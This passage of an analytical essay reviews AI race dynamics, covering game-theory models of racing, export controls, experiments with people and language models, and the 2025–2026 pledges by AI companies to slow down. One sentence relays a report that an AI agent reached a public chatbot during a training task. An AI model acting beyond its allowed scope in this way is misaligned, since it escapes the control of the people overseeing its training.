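A company that is far behind might stop competing, which would let the leader relax. In their 1983 paper *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out when this happens. A short race with made-up numbers shows their reasoning.

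Two companies compete for a patent worth $25 million, and each spends $10 million a year while it competes. The discovery takes two steps. Each step takes a company a year on average, but the exact time is random. When both are working, one of them therefore completes a step after half a year on average, and either is equally likely to be first. We can work backwards from the end of the race.

| Position | Expected gain, in millions of dollars |
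|---|---|
| Both need one more step | 25/2 − 5 = 7.5 each |
| One company needs one step, its rival needs two, and both continue | Laggard: 7.5/2 − 5 = −1.25 |
| The laggard has given up | Leader: 25 − 10 = 15 |
| Both need two steps | 15/2 − 5 = 2.5 each |

In the second row, drawing level is worth 7.5 to the laggard, but it has only an even chance of doing so before the leader finishes, and half a year of trying costs 5. The laggard therefore quits, even though it would have had a one-in-four chance of winning. In the last row, the companies start level and both compete to complete the first step, because they know that a company one step behind will give up and leave the other without a competitor.

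In another example, Fudenberg and colleagues suppose that a company's chance of making the discovery grows steadily with experience, and that both companies would lose money if neither quit. Even a tiny head start then drives the follower out immediately. The leader will be the first to have enough experience to make continuing worthwhile whatever the follower does. The follower would have to quit at that point, so it quits at the start to save its money.

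A follower stays in the race if it has some hope of overtaking the leader. It might make an early breakthrough first or catch up in secret before the leader can respond. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied the same forces in 1985 and 1987, including how falling behind discourages a competitor.

AI laggards have better reasons to continue than the company in the example. That company would keep going if the patent were worth $35 million, because it would expect to gain $1.25 million, and many people in the industry think AI is worth vastly more than it costs to develop. Laggards can also copy the leader, as DeepSeek did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model. A government that fears for its security may continue even at a loss.

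In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development has no direct cost, so a follower never has to quit to save money. In their pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader advances until it is a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses.

Gan's contest gives similar results. Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth three times what either is worth without it. Gan's formula then gives the following gains in expected value from arriving a month earlier, counting only the better odds of winning.

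| Lead | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 12 months | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| 24 months | 0.8% | 1.9% |
| 36 months | 0.3% | 1.1% |

A one-year lead reduces the pressure on the leader by about a third but slightly increases the pressure on the laggard. The laggard has less to lose, so a small improvement in its odds is larger relative to what it has.

How hostile the competitors are also matters. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, so a wide gap is safer. When hostility is high, a wide gap is more dangerous, according to the summary of that work in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

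*The IAEA Solution* examines a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement, but when technological leadership is very valuable, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

### Chips and money

Expensive computing power slows all developers down, but it also makes safety work more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that when competitors are alike, raising the price of computing power makes them safer only if performance grows faster with resources than safety does.

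Suppose the price of computing power doubles and a company on a fixed budget buys half as much for both performance and safety. If performance is proportional to computing power and safety to its square root, performance falls by 50 percent but safety by only 29 percent. The company ends up with a weaker system that is safer for its level of performance. If these relationships are reversed, safety falls by 50 percent and performance by 29 percent, and the price rise does harm. Under Gan's assumptions a price rise helps, because more chips speed up capability research but not safety learning. It is unclear whether real safety research needs so few chips.

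Subsidies can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that subsidizing a company usually makes the whole field safer if the company takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often makes the field less safe if the company is only somewhat more serious. A government that wants to back a careful company therefore has to be confident that the difference is large, which is hard to judge when every company says it is careful.

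Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster when it arrives depends on how many companies there are. The risk falls below the critical market size, where companies can spend the extra resources on safety as well as speed, and rises above it. The difference probably arises because a company that expects to gain from AGI has something to protect, while a company that races only to avoid losing cares mostly about beating its rivals, which also have more resources. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

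### Chip export controls

American export controls raise the price of computing power only for Chinese companies, so neither result about resources applies directly. If Chinese safety research needs few chips, the controls would slow capabilities more than safety. If it needs many, Chinese systems could arrive later but be less safe relative to their capabilities. The effect may also depend on whether the number of companies exceeds the critical market size. Taking resources from companies in a crowded race may lower the risk, but taking them from a few companies that would have used some of them for safety may raise it.

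The controls also widen the American lead, with effects like those in the table of leads above. Competition from China gives American companies less reason to hurry, while Chinese companies have about as much reason as before. If the controls make China more hostile, they raise what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, which increases the risk in their model.

However, export controls don't widen the gaps between American companies. Even if China dropped out, Anthropic would still have OpenAI and Google close behind it or just ahead. The controls can therefore give the United States time for safety work without giving any one American company a reason to use that time. Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of the American lead for safety work needs something else to restrain the American companies, such as a common rule or a merger.

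### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams took more risks once they knew each other's strength, at least when enmity was high. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that this effect depends on how much luck influences who wins. They keep most of the earlier model, in which a competitor's performance is its capability minus its safety level, but they no longer assume that the better performer always wins. A parameter *m*, which they call decisiveness, sets how much a lead in performance improves the odds of winning.

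Suppose two rivals are tied and one lowers its safety level by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50 percent to 55 percent if *m* is 2, 65 percent if *m* is 6, and 88 percent if *m* is 20. Cutting corners is therefore more tempting when *m* is high, because a small lead is more likely to decide the race.

If both rivals know they are level and both choose safety level *s*, the pressure to race takes the same form as for Armstrong and colleagues' teams without information. The difference is that a small cut in safety now raises the chance of winning by *m*/4 per unit given up, instead of 1/µ. With two rivals and enmity *η*, the pressure is

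*mηs*/4 − 1/2,

which is zero at *s* = 2/(*mη*). With enmity at 0.9, both rivals choose full safety if *m* is 2. They take 37 percent of the possible precautions if *m* is 6, and only 11 percent if *m* is 20.

Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, because neither thinks the laggard is likely to catch up. Public knowledge of capabilities therefore makes the race safer in some cases and more dangerous in others. On average, it is safer than each side knowing only its own capability, unless decisiveness is high. In the paper's main example, this reverses at a decisiveness (*m*) of 6. The race is always at least as safe when nobody knows even their own capability, but AI companies test their own models, so this is hardly an option for them.

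Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these results with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev said Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build long-range missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. The Americans learned from Sputnik, by contrast, that they were narrowly behind, and they launched their own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

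The missile case fits the theory less well than it first appears. The United States had more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after it knew it was ahead. Ignorance of its lead therefore can't explain why the build-up continued, though it may explain why it began. South Africa's secrecy is also weak evidence, since its neighbours weren't close to building a bomb and might not have raced in any case.

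Fudenberg and Koh are more favourable to openness because the companies in their model can respond to what they see. In one version, a company's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build before its rival reacts, so breaking away from joint pacing becomes more attractive. The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model choose their safety level only once, so they can use information to see how close the race is but not to check that a rival is holding back.

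AI companies watch each other for months, but they may also reach a point where one hurried decision settles who wins. Outside evaluators could help in the first situation without making the second worse by telling each company whether its rivals are keeping to an agreed pace, but not exactly how capable those rivals' models are.

### Publishing every finding

Gan considers a much more radical kind of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead by doing more research, because its rivals benefit just as much, so the contest for the prize disappears.

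The hazard externality disappears too. With three companies, one company's research moves the shared frontier only a third as far as it would have moved that company's own frontier. The company gets a third of the benefit of arriving earlier and bears a third of the danger, so it gives the two the same relative weight as under a common rule. The hurdle falls from 8.3 percent a month to 0.25 percent, and the companies slow to the pace of the common rule without an imposed speed limit. Patent law exists partly because inventors do less research when rivals can copy the results, but that loss of incentive can be useful when the research is dangerous.

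Gan lists three ways in which real publication would fall short.

- Companies would publish late. If one of three level companies kept its findings to itself for long enough to gain six months, its chance of winning the prize would rise from 33 to 44 percent under Gan's assumptions.
- They would keep some research private, which would bring back the reason to speed up.
- Foreign rivals would read the findings too, and Gan's model leaves those rivals out.

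Unequal computing power is another problem, because a company with far more chips than its rivals could use the same findings sooner and still win. Releasing a finished model for anyone to download isn't full publication, since its maker can keep the methods secret and start work on the next one. Today's open-weight models therefore provide little evidence about whether Gan's idea would work.

### Where the models disagree

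| Change | Usual effect on the pressure to race | What can reverse or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| More companies | Rises | Each company adds its own fixed danger |
| A wider gap | Falls for the leader | A hostile laggard may take more risks |
| Cheaper computing power for all | Companies go faster | Safety work may benefit more than performance |
| Known capabilities | Falls if rivals are far apart | Rivals are level and small leads are decisive |
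| Full, immediate publication | Falls sharply | Delays, secret research and foreign rivals |

Much of the disagreement about the number of competitors comes from whether researchers assume that another company divides the existing danger or adds to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that dividing the danger does harm even with two competitors. If the loser's safety level counts as much as the winner's and enmity is 0.9, competitors who don't know their own capabilities take up to 45 percent fewer precautions, because each controls only half of the outcome. The assumption that another company adds danger seems more realistic for AI, since every company at the frontier trains and tests its own systems. In that case, a new competitor might barely change the pressure on the others, but it would still be one more company that could cause a disaster.

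The models of how closeness affects racing differ mainly in the cost of staying in the race. Firms that fall behind in a patent race quit to save money, and an AI company may have to quit too if its investors lose patience. Governments can keep paying for much longer, so a wide lead is more likely to end a race between companies than one between the United States and China.

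## What experiments and scientific rivalry show about how people race

Most of the models so far assume that competitors work out their best reply to each other, but real people may misjudge the odds, copy a rival or follow a habit. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulate 100 AI teams that race in pairs. The teams tend to imitate whoever earns more rather than calculate their best reply.

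### Teams that copy success

A safe team in this model advances one step per round and gives up a little of its payoff to take precautions. An unsafe team avoids that loss and moves *s* times as fast, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. Some teams always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

In a short race, the final prize is worth far more than anything the teams earn along the way. Two safe teams share it equally, and so do two unsafe teams. But when *s* is 1.5, the unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast, and Han and colleagues count earnings per round, so the same prize is worth more to teams that finish sooner. If *p* is the chance of a setback, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones when 1.5(1 − *p*) is more than 1, which is when *p* is below 33 percent.

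Imitation doesn't necessarily lead teams to the better outcome, because it favours whichever strategy earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. That is three times as much, and the unsafe team also finishes 1.5 times as fast, so without setbacks it earns 4.5 times as much in the same period. Safety therefore spreads only if an unsafe team's chance of avoiding a setback is below 1 in 4.5, which means a setback risk above about 78 percent. If unsafe teams are *s* times as fast, safety is the better outcome for everyone when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads by imitation only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

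| Risk of a setback | Better for both teams | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe play | Unsafe play | Teams earn less |
| 33% to 78% | Safe play | Unsafe play | Teams earn more |
| Above 78% | Safe play | Safe play | None |

The middle zone is wide mainly because the winner takes everything. If the winner got 60 percent of the prize and the loser 40, by the same calculation safety would spread at any risk above 45 percent instead of 78, and the middle zone, where a rule is needed, would shrink from 45 percentage points to 12. Adding teams widens the middle zone and eliminates the zone where safety spreads by itself, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

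In a long race, teams care more about steady earnings than about a distant prize, and they can be more careful than is best for them. Suppose monitors catch half of all unsafe rounds and customers reject what a team made in them. With Han and colleagues' numbers, two unsafe teams would earn 1.5 each per round before any setback, and two safe teams would earn 1 each. Both teams would again do better playing unsafe if the risk of a setback is below a third. Safe play still spreads, because a safe team gets the whole market whenever its rival is caught. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

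I would be wary of basing policy on that or on the table's first row, because "better" here means better for the teams, and the calculation leaves out customers and bystanders. The last row also doesn't quite show that a rule is useless when the risk is high. If both teams in a short race are unsafe and only one becomes safe, that team gets almost nothing, so two companies could both stay unsafe where a population of 100 imitators would eventually become safe.

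### People racing for two pounds

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a related game on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

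The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for a winner who had played unsafe in every round, and proportionally lower for one who had done so less often. The loser faced no such risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play safe more often at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. Neither prediction was correct. They added the 10 percent group later. The table compares what people did with what some simple strategies would earn on average over nine rounds, the expected length of a race.

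| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Participants chose unsafe development more than half the time, even though two players who are always unsafe lose most of their earnings at 90 percent. The gains in the fourth column may explain why. A player can beat a careful rival by half a step with a single unsafe move, and one unsafe round in nine carries only a ninth of the maximum risk. That move gains the player 50 points in the safest group and still 40 in the most dangerous one. So the pressure to race against a careful rival was nearly the same in every group, although the danger varied a great deal.

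Even the difference between 64 and 56 percent is shaky. It is barely statistically significant when each person is counted separately, and not significant when the analysis accounts for partners influencing each other. The 10 percent and 60 percent groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up about 69 percent of the first group, compared with 23 percent of the second.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. If the rival had just played unsafe, the odds that a player would do so next were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 70 percent. Some of this may not be a response to the rival, since some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. The analysis that Domingos and Han planned in advance allows for such differences, and its estimate for players who had just played safe is less than half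 as large as in their main analysis.

The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. But Domingos and Han looked for this effect only after their predictions failed, and it is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. Players who had just made an unsafe choice were, if anything, more likely to make another when they were ahead.

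If laggards do take more risks here, they may be responding to the payments rather than to a fear of losing. The loser can't suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose can take the higher payments for unsafe choices with almost no risk. The weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model take the biggest risks for much the same reason. Greater risk-taking by laggards here would be compatible with the prediction that laggards in a patent race give up, because those firms quit to save money, and staying in this race costs nothing.

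Every group in the experiment faced a rival, and none played for a smaller prize, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play came from competition or whether a different reward would have reduced it.

### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues put language models into the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The averages for the seven models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent.

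A model could match people's average and still behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe 54 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as people. But Pham and colleagues found that the rival's previous move, the best predictor of a person's next move, was a very weak predictor of GPT-5.4-nano's. People also varied much more among themselves. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the games into eleven common patterns, people's games appeared in every pattern, while all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

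Claude Opus 5 responded to risk more strongly than people did. It played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. An evolutionary model of the game predicts similar behavior, with unsafe play falling from 99 percent at the low risk level to 2 percent at the high one.

The language models are poor stand-ins for AI companies. Pham and colleagues raised the models' rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points by describing the imaginary executive as very daring instead of very cautious. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third, depending on the story Pham and colleagues told it about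 the same game.

So the results depend heavily on what researchers write in the prompt, which leaves out the investors, staff and contracts that influence a real company. Even a close match with human choices would prove little about motives. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people and AI systems can behave alike without thinking alike. The study does show that researchers who simulate an AI race with language models may get a different answer if they change the model or reword the instructions.

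### Hurrying to solve proteins

Scientists race for real rewards, and structural biology has an unusually good record of how they do it. Its researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Two teams may work on the same protein without knowing how far the other has got, and the first to publish gets most of the credit. Researchers deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as the level of detail the experimental data can resolve.

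Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined 20,434 protein structures that nobody had solved before. They estimated how promising each protein had looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts scientists already knew, such as which organism it came from and how many papers discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

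The promising proteins had a roughly 10 percent chance of being the subject of a race between teams, compared with 6 percent for the unpromising ones. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years from collecting the data. Their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the average promising structure is worse than roughly three-quarters of the unpromising ones.

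The quality gap shrank by only about a tenth when Hill and Stein allowed for the size of each structure, which strongly predicts its quality, so the difficulty of solving promising proteins probably explains little of it. The gap falls to about 0.5 standard deviations when comparing projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing the most exciting proteins may explain part of it, but not most. The difference in speed is no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

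Their best test uses scientists with less to gain from coming first. Since the early 2000s, governments have funded structural genomics groups to determine the structures of a wide variety of proteins and make them public. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists'. Quality falls less steeply with a protein's promise in these groups than among other scientists. If the structures of promising proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to solve, quality would fall equally steeply for both kinds of scientist.

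This matters for the dispute over rules because these groups appear to have rushed less without anyone imposing a speed limit. They did the same kind of work as the racing rivals around them, but for a different reward. In the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Clancy concludes that competition for prestige doesn't have to produce inferior work if researchers' incentives change. I think that is probably right, but nobody assigned scientists to the two kinds of job at random. People who care less about being first may have chosen structural genomics, in which case the different reward explains only part of the difference in behavior.

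Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, which avoids that problem. They randomly varied how competitive a project seemed and asked researchers from several fields how they would handle it. Those who believed the competition was fierce planned to work faster and do fewer quality checks. These are only stated intentions, but they are consistent with the protein data.

### A small prize can be enough

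The reward for winning these races is smaller than one might expect. A companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams beaten to publication got 21 percent fewer citations and were less likely to appear in a top journal. In the paper's 2023 version, beaten teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all.

If the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the loser's gets about 79, or 44 percent of the total. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the follower in an AI race gets a share close to zero. If scientists cut corners over a difference this modest, AI companies might still hurry under a rule that left them only a small part of the present prize to compete for. But citations may understate what is at stake for a scientist, since one paper in a top journal can decide who gets a job.

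Some journals now offer "scoop protection", a promise not to reject a paper merely because a rival has just published the same finding. This reduces the reward for coming first without requiring anyone to slow down. Nobody seems to have measured whether scientists who can count on it do more careful work. The figures above suggest it would matter most at top journals, because scooped teams nearly always publish somewhere even without it.

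Rushing has been expensive, even though later teams usually solve the same protein again and eventually recover most of the lost quality. Improving a structure generally takes a whole new experiment, which costs around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumed costs. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take a few more months. In AI, people worry about disasters that no later team could repair.

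### Role-playing and real stakes

Role-playing exercises are closer in subject to the AI race but provide weaker evidence. In Intelligence Rising, players act as AI companies and governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. It describes races as destabilising and reports that players often reach international agreements but struggle to make them robust.

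These are the facilitators' impressions of games whose rules they helped to set, and those rules determine how dangerous AI is and what an agreement can achieve. No comparison group played with a smaller prize or without rivals. The exercises can reveal problems that a simple model leaves out, such as a crisis that upsets everybody's plans, but they can't measure how often those problems would occur.

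A fairly inexpensive experiment could test some of the missing conditions. Suppose Domingos and Han split the prize 60–40 between winner and loser instead of giving it all to the winner. At the highest risk, the gain from a single unsafe move against a careful rival would fall from 40 points to about 4. Other pairs could play under a common limit on unsafe moves, or in a game where one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings, which would test the hazard externality that the original game leaves out.

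Even then, it would be unclear how far the results applied to companies with billions of dollars at stake. Larger stakes might make people calculate more carefully, or they might make the prize harder to resist. Companies also have months to decide, and they can talk to each other and hire people to check the odds, while participants had two minutes per move and couldn't communicate. A participant who played safe and lost gave up a couple of pounds, but a chief executive who does the same may have to justify it to investors who can appoint someone willing to move faster.

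## Whether promises and laws to slow down hold

A chief executive who promises to slow down has to keep the promise even though investors, and perhaps a successor, would gain from breaking it. The leading AI companies have made several such promises since 2025 and have rewritten some of them.

### The record so far

In 2025 OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework, its policy on safeguards for dangerous models. A new clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause from its policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies could make these changes without anyone's permission because no one else was a party to the promises.

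OpenAI's clause may be reasonable, because a company that can drop a safeguard when a rival cheats loses less by adopting the safeguard first. Jervis thought fear of that kind of loss drove states most. But one careless developer could give every company with a similar clause grounds to drop its safeguards.

In July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in one version. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories said the world lacks tools for pacing AI development, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. The statement sets no limit and binds nobody. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination". That could matter if the race is a stag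 hunt, in which each company would slow down if it expected the others to.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and stopped training and testing its most capable models in September. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. These pauses slowed OpenAI down, but they aren't good evidence that promises hold, because a company has its own reasons to stop a system it can't contain. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report linking the September pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

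Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI matched that commitment. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also spoke in favour of pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh note, but their support did not limit how fast any company developed AI.

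The White House accord followed on 29 September. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls on models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The six companies that signed said it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later. The accord has no penalties, no limit on the speed of development, and no requirement to publish what the auditors find.

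### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic then delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards aren't good enough by January. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make the next model more capable.

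Amodei wants Congress to go much further. As Mynavi News summarises them, his five principles would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit models. The authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
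- Independent evaluators would get nearly the same access as employees.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait.
- A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, and the authorities could stop its training or deployment if it didn't.

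The waiting period would slow fast developers most. If it added 60 to 90 days between models, a company that now takes six months per model would take eight or nine, cutting its pace by about a quarter to a third. A company whose AI had reduced that time to one month would take three or four, cutting its pace by about two-thirds to three-quarters.

OpenAI's proposal has fewer details. It would limit how far AI may surpass people, and the limit could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely continuations. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between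 companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details "will matter a lot", in a post that appears in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). One missing detail is who would enforce the limits.

| Measure | Does it limit speed? | Whom does it bind? | What does a breach cost? |
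|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause, 2025 | No | OpenAI | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's change, February 2026 | No, it removes a limit | Anthropic | Nothing left to breach |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Yes, for a time | OpenAI | No set penalty |
| Amodei's essay, September | Only as a request | Anthropic, on evaluators | No set penalty |
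| White House accord, 29 September | No | Six companies, voluntarily | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's delay, 30 November | Yes, for at least six weeks | Anthropic | No set penalty |
| Amodei's five principles, 30 November | Yes, if they become law | Companies at or near the frontier | The authorities could block a model |
| OpenAI's proposed limits, 30 November | Yes, at thresholds nobody has set | Developers that adopt them | OpenAI doesn't say |

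So far, companies have slowed down only voluntarily, and they can change their minds at any time. Breaking a promise can damage a company's reputation, but investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares nine months after it dropped its pledge in February.

Amodei's outline has some chance of becoming law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill. Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, may resist. Some Democrats and their allies think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

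### What one company can achieve alone

Gan calculates what would happen if one of three racing companies slowed down and the other two responded in their own interest. At the start, the companies use half their computing power for capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Research share of the company that slows | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability if only one slows | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's benefit that one company achieves |
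|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In the first row, one company almost stops its capability research, and the world gets 27 percent of the benefit it would get if all three did the same. The other two slow down a little because they have one fewer competitor, but they still compete with each other.

By Gan's formulas, if only one of the three companies slows down, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent. It becomes safer, but its expected payoff still falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If all three slowed to the same speed, each would get more than three times what it gets from racing. So a company may sincerely want a common rule and still refuse to slow down first.

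A modest rule for every company can reduce risk more than a drastic slowdown by one. Gan finds that the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the probability of catastrophe to 47 percent, compared with 57 percent when one company nearly stops.

Gan may underestimate how much one company's decision to slow down would lead others to do the same, because the companies in the model choose one speed and keep to it. Real companies can watch a rival slow down and change their own plans. But they can also speed up again, and the White House accord does not make that less profitable. Even if all the companies voluntarily pledged to limit their speed, each could still gain by secretly breaking the pledge.

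### When retaliation is enough

Companies can sometimes keep an agreement without a court to enforce it, because each knows that if it cheats, the other will stop cooperating. Suppose the two companies in the earlier prisoner's dilemma choose again every period. Each gets 3 points a period if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a company that races alone gets 5. They agree to hold back, but if either sees the other racing, both race forever.

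Let δ be the weight a company gives to next period's points compared with this period's. Holding back for ever is then worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A company that cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later period, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that holding back is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ. The right-hand side equals 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

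Now suppose that the rival doesn't notice the cheating for four periods. The cheater gets 5 in each of them and 1 from then on, so cheating is worth

5(1 + δ + δ² + δ³) + δ⁴/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ again gives 5 − 4δ⁴. Holding back is now at least as good as cheating only if δ⁴ is at least 0.5, so δ must be at least 0.84. In general, if the cheater gets *k* good periods before retaliation starts, δ*ᵏ* must be at least 0.5.

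| Periods before retaliation | Lowest weight at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

Ordinary impatience is unlikely to make companies cheat. If a period is a month and a company discounts the future by 0.25 percent a month, as Gan assumes, it would do better to show restraint even if cheating stayed hidden for 23 years. But the discount factor δ also depends on how likely the contest is to continue. If there is a 10 percent chance each month that somebody ends the race for good, δ is at most 0.9, and a company is better off cheating once it can hide it for seven months. At 20 percent, four months is enough. Restraint is therefore harder to keep up when companies think the race will end soon, as in the Rand model with repeated rounds.

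Detection may also depend on chance. If the rival has a probability *q* of noticing in each period, a similar calculation shows that restraint is worthwhile when δ is at least 1/(1 + *q*). If *q* is 0.25, the threshold is 0.8.

Permanent retaliation deters cheating, but it lets a single false alarm end the agreement for good. Suppose δ is 0.9 and there is a 5 percent chance each period that one company wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. That risk makes the agreement worth about a fifth less to each company. Shorter retaliation does less damage. If each company notices cheating immediately, two periods of racing are enough to deter it at this δ, and both can then resume holding back. If noticing takes four periods, the retaliation has to last eight. Better inspection therefore helps deter cheating and also lets the companies restore the agreement sooner after a mistake.

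### Hidden capabilities

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lag between building and deploying new capabilities makes pacing harder to sustain, because companies retaliate more slowly when they can't see what their rivals have built. Hidden capabilities produce neither profit nor danger until a company deploys them.

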